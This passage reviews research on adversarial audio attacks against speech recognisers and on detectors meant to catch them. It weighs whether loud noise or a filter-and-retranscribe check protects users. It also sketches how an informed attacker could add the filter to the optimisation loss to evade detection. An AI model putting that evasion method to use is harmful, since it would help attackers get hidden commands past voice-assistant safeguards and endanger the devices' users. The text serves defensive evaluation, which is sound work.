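None of the adaptive speech tests follows Carlini and Wagner's advice to report how many attacks a detector catches at a false positive rate of 1%. With that figure, researchers could look for the quietest attack that gets past a usable threshold. The AUROC and the noise level of a single attack are not enough to identify it.

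### When loud noise protects the user

Pizarro and colleagues argue in both studies that loud noise would reveal the attack to a human listener. This helps only if someone is listening and can act in time, such as an employee who checks a recording before approving a payment. Nobody is listening when software processes uploaded audio automatically or when a smart speaker picks up a command in an empty room. Even an owner who hears a strange noise may not recognise it as a command, and the speaker may already have unlocked a door.

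Loud noise is also common in ordinary recordings. On the Italian LSTM and the English LSTM with a language model, the main adaptive attack was slightly quieter than the background noise in the benign clips. By peak amplitude, it was quieter on six of the seven recognisers. Even the loudest attack in the 2026 test had a segmental SNR of −0.5 decibels, higher than the −2.7 decibels for German background noise in the earlier study. A device that rejected all audio this noisy would also reject ordinary speech in many kitchens and cars.

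Computed noise may sound different from traffic or a fan, so a listener might notice it even at the same volume. Neither study reports a listening test. The attacker can also choose a recording in which people expect noise, as in Jayashankar and colleagues' urban sound attack.

### A filter as the second line of defence

Pizarro and colleagues also proposed an automatic check for loud attacks. It transcribes the recording, filters it and transcribes it again. A low-pass filter removes frequencies above 7 kHz, and spectral gating estimates a noise threshold for each frequency band and suppresses sound below it. The filters should leave benign speech mostly intact but may disable a perturbation that depends on fine detail, so a Gaussian detector flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much.

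The check correctly classified an average of 92% to 97% of recordings when the adaptive attack targeted a single score, a vote among three scores or the neural network. The average was 88% to 90% when the attack targeted a vote among seven or nine scores. The lowest result was 71%, on the Mandarin transformer. The averages fell by about two percentage points when the benign speech was noisy instead of clean.

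These figures are accuracies on equal numbers of benign and attacked recordings, so they do not directly measure the share of attacks caught. If the researchers again set the threshold to miss at most 1% of attacks, most of the errors were false alarms. An accuracy of 92% would then mean rejecting about 15% of benign speech, which is too much for everyday use. The check also needs a second pass through the recogniser, so it is slower than single-pass detection.

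The attacker in this test did not know about the filter. The loss contains the transcript and the DistriBlock score but nothing about the filtered audio. An informed attacker could add a third term,

$$\beta\, L\big(f(h(x+\delta)), \hat{y}\big),$$

where $h$ is the filter and $\beta$ a weight, so that the filtered recording also produces the target text. A low-pass filter is a simple linear operation, and gradients pass through it without difficulty. Spectral gating is less smooth but, like the recogniser, it runs in PyTorch, a toolkit that computes gradients automatically.

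Earlier work suggests this would succeed. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that blurs an image before classifying it. The blur stopped 80% of ordinary attacks, but when they treated it as an extra layer of the network, the attack worked again with no additional distortion. Pizarro and colleagues note that such input filters lose much of their effect on speech when the attacker includes them in the optimisation. Jayashankar and colleagues had already produced speech attacks that survived spectral subtraction, a related noise-reduction method.

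Several defences together may still be harder to evade than each one alone. Jayashankar and colleagues could not make the same perturbation survive both noise reduction and dropout in a reasonable time, and attackers needed much more noise to evade the combined detectors of 2026 than to evade their components separately. But nobody appears to have tested DistriBlock and the filter together against an attacker who optimises against both. Pizarro and colleagues report the filter's results only for the loud two-score attacks, so whether it detects the quieter ones is also unknown.
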